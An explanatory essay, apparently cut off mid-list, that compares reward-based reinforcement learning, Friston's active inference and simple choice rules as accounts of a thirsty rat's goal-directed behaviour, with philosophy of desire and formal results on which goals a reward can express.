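# Does goal-directed behaviour need a separate reward mechanism? Drives, inference and the cost of each explanation

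## The question, and a thirsty rat as the example

Goal-directed behaviour depends on what an animal stands to gain by it. A thirsty rat runs to a water spout, but an hour later, when it is full of water, the same rat ignores the spout. According to *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, an action is goal-directed when it combines knowledge of what the action leads to with the value of that outcome. The knowledge is fairly easy to make sense of, but people argue about how to understand the value.

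Does an animal need a mechanism for valuing outcomes that is separate from its knowledge of the world? Much of psychology, economics and machine learning has assumed that it does. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) proposes doing without one. In this account, an animal predicts what it will sense and acts to make the predictions come true, and to an observer it looks as if it is seeking rewards. Other researchers use rules that reproduce an animal's choices but contain neither values nor predictions. These models can fit the same observations, so the dispute is about epistemology as much as neuroscience.

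### A rat at a junction

A thirsty rat is in a T-shaped maze. At the junction it can turn left, where it finds water on 80% of visits, or right, where it finds water on 20%. The odds never change, and the rat has to learn them by trying. After some practice it mostly goes left, but it still tries the right arm now and then.

Laboratories run tasks much like this one. *Neural Signals Related to Outcome Evaluation Are Stronger in CA1 than CA3*, a study of two regions of the hippocampus, describes four rats whose water was restricted until they weighed 80–85% of their normal weight. The rats then chose between the two ends of a modified T-maze for 40 microlitres of water at a time, about a drop. In *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, Nicoletti and Celani (2026) worked with data from mice that chose between two water ports with the same 80% and 20% odds, but the good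 and bad ports had a 2% chance of swapping after every trial. The rat with fixed odds has a simpler task than either, which makes it a good example. It is a poor test of theories, though, because almost any theory can explain why the rat turns left.

A reward model assigns a number to each outcome, such as 1 for a drink when the rat is thirsty and 0 for a dry spout. The rat keeps a running estimate of the average value of each turn, and with experience the estimates settle near 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. It usually takes the turn with the higher estimate, and some randomness in the choice accounts for its occasional right turns. The value of a drink depends on thirst. Once the rat has drunk its fill, a drink is worth close to 0 and the rat has no reason to favour either arm.

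An inference model contains no such number. The rat has a model of what it will sense, which includes a nearly fixed prediction that its body will be well hydrated. On this account, wanting water is the same thing as expecting to have drunk. A dry mouth conflicts with the prediction. The rat could in principle end the conflict by coming to expect thirst, but because the prediction is nearly fixed, it has to wet its mouth instead. Given what the rat knows about the maze, turning left is the more likely way to do that.

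A fixed rule can be much cruder than either. Suppose the rat repeats its last turn if that turn brought water, and otherwise takes the other one. After visiting the left arm, it has an 80% chance of having found water and therefore going left again. After visiting the right arm, it has an 80% chance of having found nothing and therefore switching to the left. Its next turn is thus left with 80% probability whatever it did last, and an observer sees a rat that clearly prefers the better arm. The rule uses water only as a signal, and a bell would work as well. It doesn't rank a drink above a dry spout or predict anything. The benefits of water may well help explain how training or evolution produced the rule, but the rat doesn't need that history to follow it.

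The rule that Nicoletti and Celani extracted from the mouse data is a more serious version. It has four internal states. In two, the animal is in effect committed to one port or the other, and the other two lie in between. A drink tends to move the animal towards commitment, and a failure tends to move it back towards the middle. Without any model of the environment, the rule closely reproduced how often the mice picked the better port and how they switched when the better port changed.

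### Drive, reward, generative model, surprise

A drive is an internal state that a theorist posits to explain why an organism pursues a kind of outcome. The rat at the junction shows why theorists posit one. The maze and the odds are the same on Monday and Tuesday, but on Monday the rat runs for water and on Tuesday, after a night with a full bottle, it sits and grooms. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, traces the concepts of drives, needs, motives and desires to the observation that an agent's present surroundings are not enough to predict what it will do.

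An organism pursues the object of a terminal drive for its own sake, and the object of an instrumental drive because it leads to something else the organism wants. The rat's pull towards the left arm is instrumental, since it ought to fade if someone moved the water to the right. Thirst looks terminal, although one could argue that it too only serves something further, such as a body in working order. Philosophers distinguish intrinsic from instrumental desires in the same way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) notes that one desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep.

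Reward here means a number that a model assigns to outcomes and that the agent in the model maximises. Laboratory papers also call the water itself the reward, which causes much confusion. Everyone in the dispute accepts that rats need water and learn where to find it, but they disagree about whether an explanation of the rats' behaviour needs the number.

A generative model is an agent's probability model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations. For the rat, a hidden state might be whether the left spout has water today, and the observation is a wet or dry tongue. The model has to specify how probable each hidden state is before the rat licks the spout, and how probable each observation is given each state.

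Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to an observation. It measures improbability, so a rat's surprise can be high without the rat feeling anything. If the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to water on the left, a drink there has a surprise of about 0.3 bits and a dry spout about 2.3 bits. An animal generally cannot calculate its surprise exactly, so Friston and his co-authors propose that it minimises a computable upper bound, the variational free energy.

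If the rat's generative model records only the facts of the maze, a dry spout becomes the expected outcome on the right, at 0.3 bits of surprise, and a drink becomes the surprising one. Averaged over many visits, the surprise is about 0.72 bits in each arm. A rat with this model that only wanted to avoid surprise would have no reason to prefer the arm with the water. Whatever sends the rat left must come from another part of the model, which makes a well-watered body probable and a dehydrated one improbable. Friston and colleagues rely on this part to answer the objection that a surprise-avoiding creature should find a dark room and stay there. They reply that the creature could not stay indefinitely because it would eventually meet surprising states, and dehydration is one of their two examples. Critics suspect that this part of the model is a preference for water relabelled as a prediction.

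### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

The suspicion rests on an old picture of action that philosophers call Humean, after David Hume. As Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum define it in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, explaining an action taken as a means to something requires both a belief and a desire, desires do not reduce to beliefs, and only desires can move anyone to act. A rat that believes the water is on the left stays where it is until it also wants water.

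Bennett (1991) argued in *How to read minds in behavior* that an observer can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only by already knowing what it believes, and vice versa. A rat that turns left may believe that the water is on the left and want it, or believe that the water is on the right and want to avoid it. Even a hundred left turns would fit both explanations. To tell which is right, the observer has to vary the rat's thirst or its evidence about where the water is.

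Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A rat that finds the left spout dry twenty times in a row should lower its estimate of the chance of water there, changing its belief to fit the world. When the rat is thirsty, it goes and drinks rather than ceasing to want water, so the world changes to fit its desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens beliefs to declarative sentences, which the world makes true or false, and desires to imperatives, which someone fulfils by changing the world. Philosophers disagree about what this comparison literally means. Some take it to mean that beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires. Others take it causally, so that the world tends to produce true beliefs while desires tend to produce a world that satisfies them. The causal version is easier to apply to a rat, since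 it is hard to see in what sense the maze ought to contain water.

Reward models fit the Humean picture closely. The odds of each arm are the belief, the number attached to a drink is the desire, and the model stores the two separately. This helps when the value of something changes but the facts about where to find it do not. If the water on the left turns foul, the rat can stop going there while still believing, correctly, that it would find water on 80% of visits. Junker and colleagues discuss a similar case from the philosopher Colin Klein. A thirsty person who acts on the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" needs that prediction to be firm, because otherwise a spell of thirst would count as evidence against it. But the same person needs to drop the prediction on learning that the water is contaminated. If there are only predictions, it is not obvious how one prediction can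 be both firm and open to correction.

An inference theorist can keep both directions of fit without positing separate desires. Predictions do both jobs, since some change to fit the evidence while others stay fixed until action makes them true. This account may not hold once the models include planning, and Junker and colleagues think that more recent versions implicitly reintroduce desires.

Whether the rule-following rat desires anything is harder to say, because it depends on what a desire is. On the simplest philosophical theory, an organism desires whatever it is disposed to bring about, so a rat that keeps ending up at the better spout would seem to have a desire. A stricter theory requires the organism to be disposed to do whatever it *believes* will bring the outcome about, and a rat that follows a rule without beliefs doesn't meet that requirement. A third theory identifies desires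 with the mechanisms that drive learning from reward, so a rat that drinks but never learns from reward would have no desires.

### From Hull to Friston

Psychologists adopted the concept of drives to discuss motives without referring to minds. Behaviourists had rejected "goal" and "intention" as unscientific, according to *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*. In 1943, Clark Hull treated a drive as an intervening variable between causes that an experimenter can control, such as hours without water, and effects that an experimenter can measure, such as more vigorous responding. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, note that Hull tied hunger and thirst directly to a bodily lack of food or water. They are more critical of the needs for competence, status or belonging that psychologists later modelled on hunger.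 These needs correspond to no simple physiological deficit, and positing such a need names the source of the behaviour without explaining how that source works, which they call the black-box problem. They grant that such constructs predict new behaviour, which a circular explanation could not do.

*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned two actions, one for food pellets and one for a sugar solution. When the experimenters then made the rats thirsty, they did more of the action that produced the solution only if they had already had a chance to drink it while thirsty. Apparently thirst did not increase the learned action by itself, and the rats first had to find out what the solution was worth to them when they were thirsty.

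The next generation of theories put worth into numbers. In reinforcement learning, a family of methods, an agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. Friston and colleagues list related approaches: the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning in psychology, temporal difference learning in machine learning and computational neuroscience, and expected utility theory in economics. All of them reduce the problem of how to behave to maximising expected reward (or utility).

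Their 2009 paper called this "a slight misdirection". Instead of a reward function, they specified a probability distribution over the states an agent should end up in, and let the agent act to make its sensations match. This solved the mountain-car problem, a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back away from its target. They reported that they did not need reward, value or utility.

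### Three questions that are easy to run together

If that claim is right, inference can reproduce behaviour that people had explained by reward. That does not yet show that any animal works this way, and it is not on its own a reason to prefer one model to the other. Discussions of the subject move between these points, often within a paragraph. The 2009 abstract goes from a simulated car to the role of dopamine in the brain, though it qualifies that step with "may".

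Whether inference can reproduce the behaviour is a mathematical question that a proof or a simulation can settle. Reproducing it is also easier than it sounds. Nicoletti and Celani point out that a rule of their type can copy any agent over a limited stretch of time if it has enough internal states. With two turns and two outcomes, copying the rat over ten visits to the junction would take about a million states, and the model would only have memorised the rat's behaviour.

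Choices alone will rarely settle whether brains work that way, because a model can match every turn the rat makes and still have parts that correspond to nothing in the rat. The useful evidence comes from recordings of neurons and from interventions that change one thing at a time, such as switching the rat from hunger to thirst.

When both models fit, deciding which to believe is a question about evidence. Watching more of the rat's turns cannot answer it if both models give the same probability to every sequence of turns. Nicoletti and Celani found a small example of this. For one of their simulated agents, several rules with different internal workings produced exactly the same behaviour, and they concluded that each was an equally valid description of the agent's strategy. That is a reasonable conclusion about a strategy, but someone who wants to know whether the rat has a reward signal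 in its head may also need to look to physiology, simplicity, or a Bayesian comparison of the models that accounts for their complexity.

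## The case for a separate reward system

A reward model of the rat at the junction needs only two equations. One revises the rat's estimate of what each turn is worth, and the other converts those estimates into choices.

### Learning what a turn is worth

For each turn the rat stores a value V, its current estimate of the reward that the turn will bring. After taking the turn it receives a reward r, which is 1 for water and 0 for a dry spout. The difference r − V is the prediction error. The rat moves its estimate part of the way towards what it received:

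V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1 and the rat starts with V = 0 for the left turn. On its first visit it finds water, so the error is 1 and V rises to 0.1. Finding water again on the second visit gives an error of 0.9 and raises V to 0.19. If it finds no water on the third visit, the error is −0.19 and V falls to 0.171.

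The estimate stops drifting when the gains and losses cancel. At V = 0.8, a drink adds 0.2α on 80% of visits and a dry spout subtracts 0.8α on the other 20%, so the average change is zero. The same calculation gives 0.2 for the right turn. V averages about 0.52 after ten visits to the left arm and about 0.70 after twenty. Because each visit moves the estimate, it keeps varying around 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 at this learning rate. A smaller α would make the estimate steadier, but the rat would be slower to notice a change in the odds.

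To choose, the rat applies a formula called the softmax rule:

P(left) = e^(βV_left) / (e^(βV_left) + e^(βV_right))

The parameter β controls how much a difference in value affects the rat's choice. At β = 0 the rat chooses at random, and at very high β it almost always takes the better turn. If β = ln 9, or about 2.2, a difference of one point makes the better turn nine times as likely as the other. The two arms differ by 0.6, so the odds of going left are 9^0.6 to 1, or about 3.74 to 1, which is a probability of 0.789. The rat that repeats a successful turn and otherwise switches goes left with probability 0.8, and the two probabilities would be hard to tell apart.

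In a longer maze, the error has to include expected later rewards. Temporal difference learning uses r + γV(next place) − V(this place), where γ discounts later rewards. For a rat that goes left 79% of the time, reaching the junction is worth about 0.67. With γ = 0.9, the corridor before it comes to be worth about 0.61, although the rat never finds water there. Many neuroscientists think dopamine carries this kind of error signal.

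This arithmetic doesn't yet separate value from belief, because the 0.8 combines how often the rat finds water (80% of visits) with how much a drink is worth (1), and the rat has stored only the product. When the rat is full, a drink is worth 0, but its value for the left turn stays at 0.8 until it goes there and gets nothing it wants. After ten such visits, the value is still 0.28. A rat that stores the chance of water and the worth of a drink separately can multiply them whenever it has to choose, so its values for both turns drop to 0 as soon as it is full. Researchers call a learner that stores only the products model-free, and one that works out values from its knowledge of the world model-based. The arguments for keeping value separate from belief mostly favour the model-based rat.

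### Why keep value apart from belief?

If foul water makes a drink at either spout worth −1, the model-based rat needs only a taste to find this out. Its values become −0.8 for left and −0.2 for right, and its probability of going left falls from 0.789 to 0.211, with no change in its beliefs about the maze. A rat that stored only products would have to relearn each arm's value by visiting it.

*Desire Beyond Belief* follows the philosopher David Lewis in representing a rational agent by two separate functions. C gives the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in each proposition, and V gives the value the agent places on that proposition being true. The agent uses both functions to work out what an act is worth. For the rat, V(left) = C(water | left) × V(water) + C(dry | left) × V(dry), which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

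Lewis held that any values can go with any credences. For example, a rat could know the exact odds of finding water at each spout in a maze and still prefer the dry spouts. It would soon die, but its beliefs about the maze would be accurate. This fits the Humean picture, but anti-Humeans reply that rationality rules out some combinations. They might say that a rational person who believes something is good must also want it.

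Lewis argued against the simplest anti-Humean view, which holds that the strength of an agent's desire for A equals the agent's credence that A is good. Learning that A is true shouldn't change how much A is worth to the agent, so it shouldn't change the credence that A is good either. The propositions "A" and "A is good" must therefore be independent. Suppose that each has a probability of 1/2, so the four combinations have a probability of 1/4 each. The agent then learns only that at least one of the propositions is true. Three combinations remain, with a probability of 1/3 each. The credence that A is good is now 2/3, but conditional on A it is 1/2. On this view, the same desire must therefore have two different strengths after the agent learns this one fact.

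The proof has not settled the matter. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject its assumption that learning A leaves the worth of A unchanged. *Desire Beyond Belief* suggests another way to avoid its conclusion. If "good" is like "here" or "now", what it refers to may shift with the agent's state of mind, so the agent's beliefs before and after learning something needn't be about the same proposition. The proof also does not apply to the inference account of the rat, which equates wanting water with expecting to have drunk and doesn't involve goodness.

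A simpler objection does apply to that account. Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, makes it in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, an essay attacking Friston's general theory that living things minimise free energy. Byrnes points out that people can want something without expecting it, and expect something without wanting it. For example, a rat that has turned right expects a dry spout but wants water. An inference theorist therefore needs both fixed and correctable predictions.

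In an online discussion, Byrnes argues that keeping desires apart from beliefs also guards against wishful thinking. He doesn't keep opening his wallet expecting to find a wad of cash, however welcome it would be. He attributes this to different parts of the brain learning from different errors. A model of the world learns from failed predictions about the senses, while a "critic" learns to estimate how much reward is coming, much as V does above. Neither learns by maximising reward. A rat that revised its beliefs in whichever direction promised more reward would come to believe that every spout was full. A subtler problem arises if a rat assumes that it is about to drink, because ordinary reasoning from that assumption will lead it to conclude that the spout in front of it contains water.

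Byrnes also argues that a brain can't use the same algorithm to correct predictions and to improve actions, even if a single equation covers both. When the rat predicts water and finds none, it learns from its tongue what it should have predicted. But when it turns left and finds nothing, it still doesn't know whether turning right would have been better. It can therefore correct its predictions through what machine learning researchers call supervised learning, but it has to improve its actions by trial and error.

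This is a good reason to expect at least two kinds of learning, but the two kinds do not correspond to belief and value. As Byrnes notes, the critic also learns from errors that show what it should have estimated. The algorithms differ in whether they learn to estimate or to act, so an animal could have both kinds of learning and no separate reward signal. It would still need some way to stop its fixed predictions about its body from distorting its beliefs about the maze.

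### Reward as the only principle

Some researchers give reward a much larger role. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of the rewards an agent receives over time, where each reward is a single number. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes the bolder hypothesis that perception, knowledge, language and the other abilities associated with intelligence serve the maximisation of reward.

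Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel that acts to minimise its hunger. To do this in a real wood, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead any squirrel that might steal them. It doesn't need a separate reward for remembering, because a squirrel that forgets will go hungry. By the same reasoning, knowing the odds is useful to the rat because it leads to water. Silver and colleagues treat perception similarly. The consequences of failing to recognise a crocodile depend on whether an animal is walking or swimming, so what the animal needs to perceive depends on what it is doing and what it stands to lose.

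Silver and colleagues also think that the choice of reward may not matter much. An agent rewarded for each round pebble it collected might eventually have to learn about tides, build tools and persuade people to help. Their evidence that a simple reward can produce varied skills comes from AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. In Go it learned openings, local tactics and how to play safe when ahead, and the same method learned quite different skills in chess. But board games have fixed rules and a clear winner. Silver and colleagues conjecture that the same would happen in richer environments, but they don't guarantee how much experience the learning would take.

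Some proponents of a separate reward system argue that prediction alone is not enough, because a good predictor still needs a way to choose what to do. They accept that minimising surprise might produce several natural abilities, but object that it can't direct an agent towards a wide range of goals. This objection is weaker against the 2009 model by Friston and colleagues, which lets the theorist specify the states the agent should end up in.

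Even if reward is enough to produce intelligence, it may not be necessary. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) raises the possibility that reward is necessary, but only in the sense that any system able to achieve all goals would have to maximise reward at least implicitly. A rat could maximise reward implicitly without a reward signal in its brain. Silver and colleagues say little about what is inside the agent, and they count the reward signal as part of the environment.

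Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, dispute the assumption that reward can be a single number. A rat, for example, has to weigh water against food, warmth and the risk of meeting a cat. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but this works only for some preferences.

### Which goals can a reward express?

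If almost anything counts as a goal, the reward hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows this for the goal of following a fixed rule: the agent gets +1 each time it does what the rule prescribes and −1 each time it doesn't. The rat that repeats successful turns and switches after unsuccessful ones then maximises reward, as long as the model keeps track of the rat's last turn and its result. But this reward only restates the rule, so it explains nothing. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

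Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on those histories. They then prove which preferences a reward can express. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: the rat can compare any two gambles, even if it turns out to be indifferent between them.
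- Transitivity: if it prefers water to food and food to a shock, it prefers water to a shock.
- Independence: if it prefers water to food, it also prefers a coin toss between water and a shock to a coin toss between food and a shock.
- Continuity: if it ranks food between water and a shock, some gamble on water and a shock is exactly as good to it as food.

An agent that meets these conditions has a utility function u over whole histories. One could then define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises u. The trouble is that this reward might depend on everything that had ever happened to the rat, which would therefore need a perfect memory to calculate it. A Markov reward depends only on the latest observation and action, and it requires a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose that the rat prefers future A to future B, and that the same step t now comes before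 each of them. The strength of its preference may shrink by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but the step may not affect the preference in any other way. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t·h is the history that starts with step t and continues with h. Its value is the reward for t plus the discounted value of h.

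Many goals that seem sensible fail these conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward can't express goals that an agent is unable to compare or to measure on a common scale. Limits on risk can also break independence. Suppose that a rat wants as much water as possible but refuses any plan with more than a 10% chance of meeting a cat. It prefers a safe sip in its burrow to a long drink at a pool where the risk is 20%. Now suppose that it follows its chosen plan only if a coin lands heads, and otherwise stays at home with nothing. The pool plan's risk falls to 10%, which the rat accepts, so its preference reverses and it chooses the pool. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent maximises one reward subject to a limit on another.

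Bowling and colleagues regard such preferences as outside their notion of goals. Psychologists have found that people often break the conditions too, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are separate from how the person behaves in pursuing them. This defence is harder to apply to a rat, because an observer must infer its goals almost entirely from its behaviour.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had earlier identified tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. A Markov reward depends only on where the rat is and how it moves, so it can't single out this behaviour. If always going north and always going east both earn the maximum, then north and east are both optimal moves at every position, and a rat that zigzags between them also earns the maximum.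 *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that, for any such reward, each situation has a set of best actions and every way of choosing among them is optimal.

So no Markov reward makes going left 79% of the time the only optimal policy for the rat in the T-maze. If left is better, the rat should always go left, and if the two turns are equally good, any mixture is as good as any other. The reward for water doesn't explain the occasional right turns, which come from the softmax rule the modeller added. Those turns may help a rat that is still learning, or they may be noise.

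Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by generating random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies, and an algorithm checked whether any reward made exactly those policies optimal. In almost every setting they tried, some of the 200 sampled tasks had no such reward. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Rewards could express more tasks when the acceptable policies had to beat all the others but did not have to be equally good.

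Some of these failures disappear if the state includes more information. For example, if it records the direction of the rat's last step, a reward of 1 for repeating that direction makes running straight the best policy. Bowling and colleagues mention a similar repair for one of the two types of counterexample that Abel and colleagues found. In the other type, the designer cares what the agent would do in a place it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this type because the policies it distinguishes produce identical histories.

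### When the reward depends on the rat

Reinforcement learning usually treats reward as a function of the environment, but the value of a drink to a rat seems to depend on how thirsty the rat is. Byrnes's essay gives a similar example, a lizard whose reward is the outside temperature when it feels cold and minus that temperature when it feels hot.

The standard reply is to treat the body as part of the environment. Silver and colleagues do this by defining the agent as only the part that makes decisions. The rat's hydration is then a fact about the environment, so the reward can be 1 for water when the rat is dehydrated and 0 when it isn't. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, calls this "externalizing" an internal property, using hunger as his example.

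Gershman is mainly interested in how agents choose their goals. In his framework, a higher-level process selects a goal, and the agent then receives a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else. The higher-level process scores possible goals with a "subjective function" that depends on the agent's state. He acknowledges that a single-level model can always represent this arrangement if its state includes enough information. He keeps two levels partly because an agent that has fixed its goal has far fewer states to consider, which makes computation easier. However, the agent may persist with a bad goal, as people often do. Because one-level and two-level models can describe the same choices, where a theorist draws the boundary between levels doesn't show how the rat's brain is organised.

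Gershman proposes a subjective function equal to the sum of the prediction errors the agent can expect, with later errors discounted. The intermediate estimates cancel, leaving U = V − V̂, the true value minus the agent's current estimate. If going left is worth 0.8 and the rat's estimate is 0.3, then U is 0.5. Once the rat has learned the true value, U is 0, and a rat that cared only about U would lose interest in the water. Gershman therefore also considers a weighted average of U and V, so that a goal the agent has mastered keeps some of its attraction.

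Gershman argues that this helps explain why animals sometimes seek useless information and people sometimes avoid useful information. Pigeons in one experiment preferred a 50% chance of food to certain food, as long as a coloured light told them early whether the food was coming. People at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid genetic testing. The theory predicts the pigeons' choice if they underestimate the value of the gamble, and the avoidance of testing if people are too optimistic. There is separate evidence that people at risk are too optimistic. The pigeons' pessimism is a hypothesis, although it fits the finding that they choose the gamble mainly when the delay between the light and the food is long. Gershman says that the framework is not yet a fully worked-out algorithm.

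Agents that set their own rewards could also deceive themselves in a way that Byrnes's separation doesn't prevent. A rat with accurate beliefs about the maze could still assign high reward to dry spouts and die of thirst. Gershman expects natural selection to remove such animals. He adds that an agent guided by expected prediction error would gain nothing by making everything rewarding, because the errors would fall to zero once it expected reward everywhere.

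## The case that predictions alone can drive action

Friston and colleagues do without reward by using one quantity, variational free energy, to explain both what an animal believes and what it does. Most objections concern a single step in their argument, where a prediction becomes too firm for evidence to change.

### A bound on surprise

Suppose the rat stands at the junction and hears a drip from the left. It hears a drip half the time when the left spout has water and a tenth of the time when the spout is dry. The spout has water on 80% of visits, so the probability of a drip is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The drip's surprise is therefore 1.25 bits.

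To get that figure, the rat had to add up every hidden state that could have produced the drip. There are only two here, but outside a maze there are far too many. The rat can work instead with a guess Q, a probability distribution over hidden states that it takes from some conveniently simple family. The free energy of that guess, given an observation d, is

F = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x) / P(x, d)]

The sum runs over the hidden states x, and P(x, d) is the probability that the generative model gives to x and d occurring together. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *The lure of free energy*, a critical post on his blog, shows how this relates to surprise. Since P(x, d) = P(x | d) × P(d), the formula splits into two parts:

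F = KL(Q ‖ P(x | d)) − log P(d)

The first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the guess is from the answer Bayes' theorem would give. The second part, −log P(d), is the surprise. The divergence is never negative, so the free energy is never lower than the surprise.

If the rat ignores the drip and keeps its 80% probability that the water is on the left, its free energy is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.02), or about 1.46 bits. Updating by Bayes' theorem raises that probability to about 95% and lowers the free energy to 1.25 bits, which is the surprise of hearing the drip. Further changes in belief can't lower it, but the rat can still act to change what it hears. Silence has a probability of 0.58 and a surprise of only 0.79 bits, so a rat with no other predictions would minimise its free energy by covering its ears.

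Schwarz points out that "the brain minimises free energy" can mean either that the brain uses this particular method to approximate Bayesian inference, which is a substantive hypothesis, or only that it approximates Bayesian inference somehow. The second claim could be true even if the brain used a different method, such as random sampling.

### How a firm prediction becomes a drive

For the rat to look for water, its model also has to include a prediction about its own body. Put hydration on a scale where 100 is full. The rat predicts m = 100, its senses give a reading of s = 80, and it has to settle on an estimate μ. If the errors follow bell curves, the free energy, leaving out constants, is

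F = ½π_s(s − μ)² + ½π_p(μ − m)²

The two πs are precisions, or inverse variances: π_s for the senses and π_p for the prediction. Perception lowers F by moving μ to the precision-weighted average of the sensed 80 and the predicted 100. If π_s is 1 and π_p is 1/9, the estimate is 82, and the rat has mostly accepted that it is dry. If π_p is 9 instead, the estimate is 98, which differs from the sensed value by 18 points rather than 2.

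Action can lower F only by changing s. In this scheme it pushes s towards μ with a force proportional to the gap between them, and the push towards the water is nine times as strong for the rat with the firm prediction. That rat's push doubles if its hydration falls to 60, and disappears once it has drunk enough. A firm enough prediction that "I will have water" therefore works much like thirst. The weaker prediction also gives some push, but fatigue or a competing drive could easily overcome it.

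Friston and colleagues first demonstrated that predictions alone can drive action with an agent that received no reward. The agent predicted that it would move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path from chaos theory, in an environment where anything left alone would come to rest. The prediction allowed very little uncertainty, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003. The agent moved around the loops, and when the experimenters applied outside forces, it pushed back and hardly left its path. With action switched off, the same forces made it drift around its resting point.

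### The car on the hill

The mountain-car problem is harder, because the car has to back away from its target and up the opposite slope to gain momentum. A reinforcement learner would learn this by estimating the value of each combination of position and speed. Friston and colleagues instead exposed the car to a world where it reached the target without trying.

They built this world by adding forces that depended on the car's position and speed. They specified how often the car should be in each state, with most of its time spent close to the target, and adjusted the forces until the car's long-run behaviour matched this as closely as possible. In the finished world, wherever the car started, the forces carried it up the opposite slope and then to the target.

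The car then had 16 training trials, each 32 seconds long, with its own actions switched off. Random pushes knocked it away from the target, and it sensed its position and speed as the forces brought it back. It already had the right form of equation for these forces and had to learn only the numbers in it. By the end of training, its estimates roughly matched the true values, so it expected the forces to bring it to the target.

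For the test, the experimenters removed the helpful forces and switched learning off and action on. The car still expected to accelerate as it had in training. When it didn't, it used its engine to make up the difference. It backed away, gained momentum, climbed the hill and kept pushing to stop itself sliding back down. A simulated wind hardly affected it.

When Friston and colleagues made the car's expectations less precise, it rocked back and forth more cautiously, building up more momentum than it needed. With still less precision it wavered at the bottom, and finally it stopped attempting the climb. They compare this to the reduced movement seen in Parkinson's disease, and suggest that dopamine may signal the precision of predictions rather than errors in predicting reward.

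An obvious objection is that the experimenters supplied the goal. Friston and colleagues concede that one could say they had "done all the hard work" in building the training world, and they even describe the distribution they aimed for as a value function of states. They reply that only they had desired states in mind, and that the car just had to learn how its world worked, without ever having to optimise a policy.

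This is a fair answer about what the car computes. It calculates no values during the test, so an agent can reach a goal without an internal reward signal. But the simulation doesn't show that reward was unnecessary to the whole arrangement, because the experimenters' preferences determined what the car learned to expect. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* describes a later version of the task in which the car finds its goal almost immediately without this training, but only "when supplied with a cost-function".

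Animals have no experimenter to build them a training world, but Friston and colleagues reply that no one needs to specify desired states for them, because the states an animal keeps returning to make it the kind of thing it is. On this view, "rewards are just sensory states that are visited frequently". Schwarz objects that what animals seek often differs from what is typical of their species. Many insects have thousands of offspring, nearly all of which die very young, yet these offspring don't seek death. Animals also go to great lengths to mate, even though mating can be very rare. Natural selection should make animals seek whatever promotes fitness, whether it is common or rare.

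### The dark room

*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) discusses in more detail the objection that an animal avoiding surprise should sit in a dark room. Friston, Chris Thornton and Andy Clark wrote the paper as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

Thornton begins with a dilemma. If he goes to a football match and finds the players running around the edge of the pitch, he can reduce his surprise by deciding that he is at an athletics meeting. But how surprising the runners are depends on the interpretation he starts with, so surprise reduction can't explain where that interpretation came from without circular reasoning. If the agent has no interpretation and only counts how often each sensation occurs, the explanation is no longer circular, but the best policy is then to block out sensations or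 go to the dullest place available.

Friston replies that surprise is always relative to a model, because it measures how improbable sensations are for the agent experiencing them. Sensations in a dark room vary little, so their entropy is low, but they can still be improbable for that agent. Suppose that a rat's model gives a 99% probability to being well hydrated in any given hour. After a day or so in a dark room with no water, the rat's sensations don't vary at all, yet each hour has a surprise of about 6.6 bits, compared with about 0.01 bits for an hour in which it has had enough to drink. A rat with this model leaves the room. A cave animal stays because it has a different model, and Friston notes that such animals exist.

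This solves the dark-room problem as a puzzle about rats. It does so by letting the agent's model contain whatever is needed to get it out of the room, and Thornton's answer is that a principle with this much freedom is true by definition. He imagines four camera robots at a football ground. All of them minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities in different ways. A blob of pink appears in the corner of each robot's picture:

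- The first robot expects colours to come from solid objects in ordinary light. It moves about to get a sharper view of the blob and crashes into a barrier.
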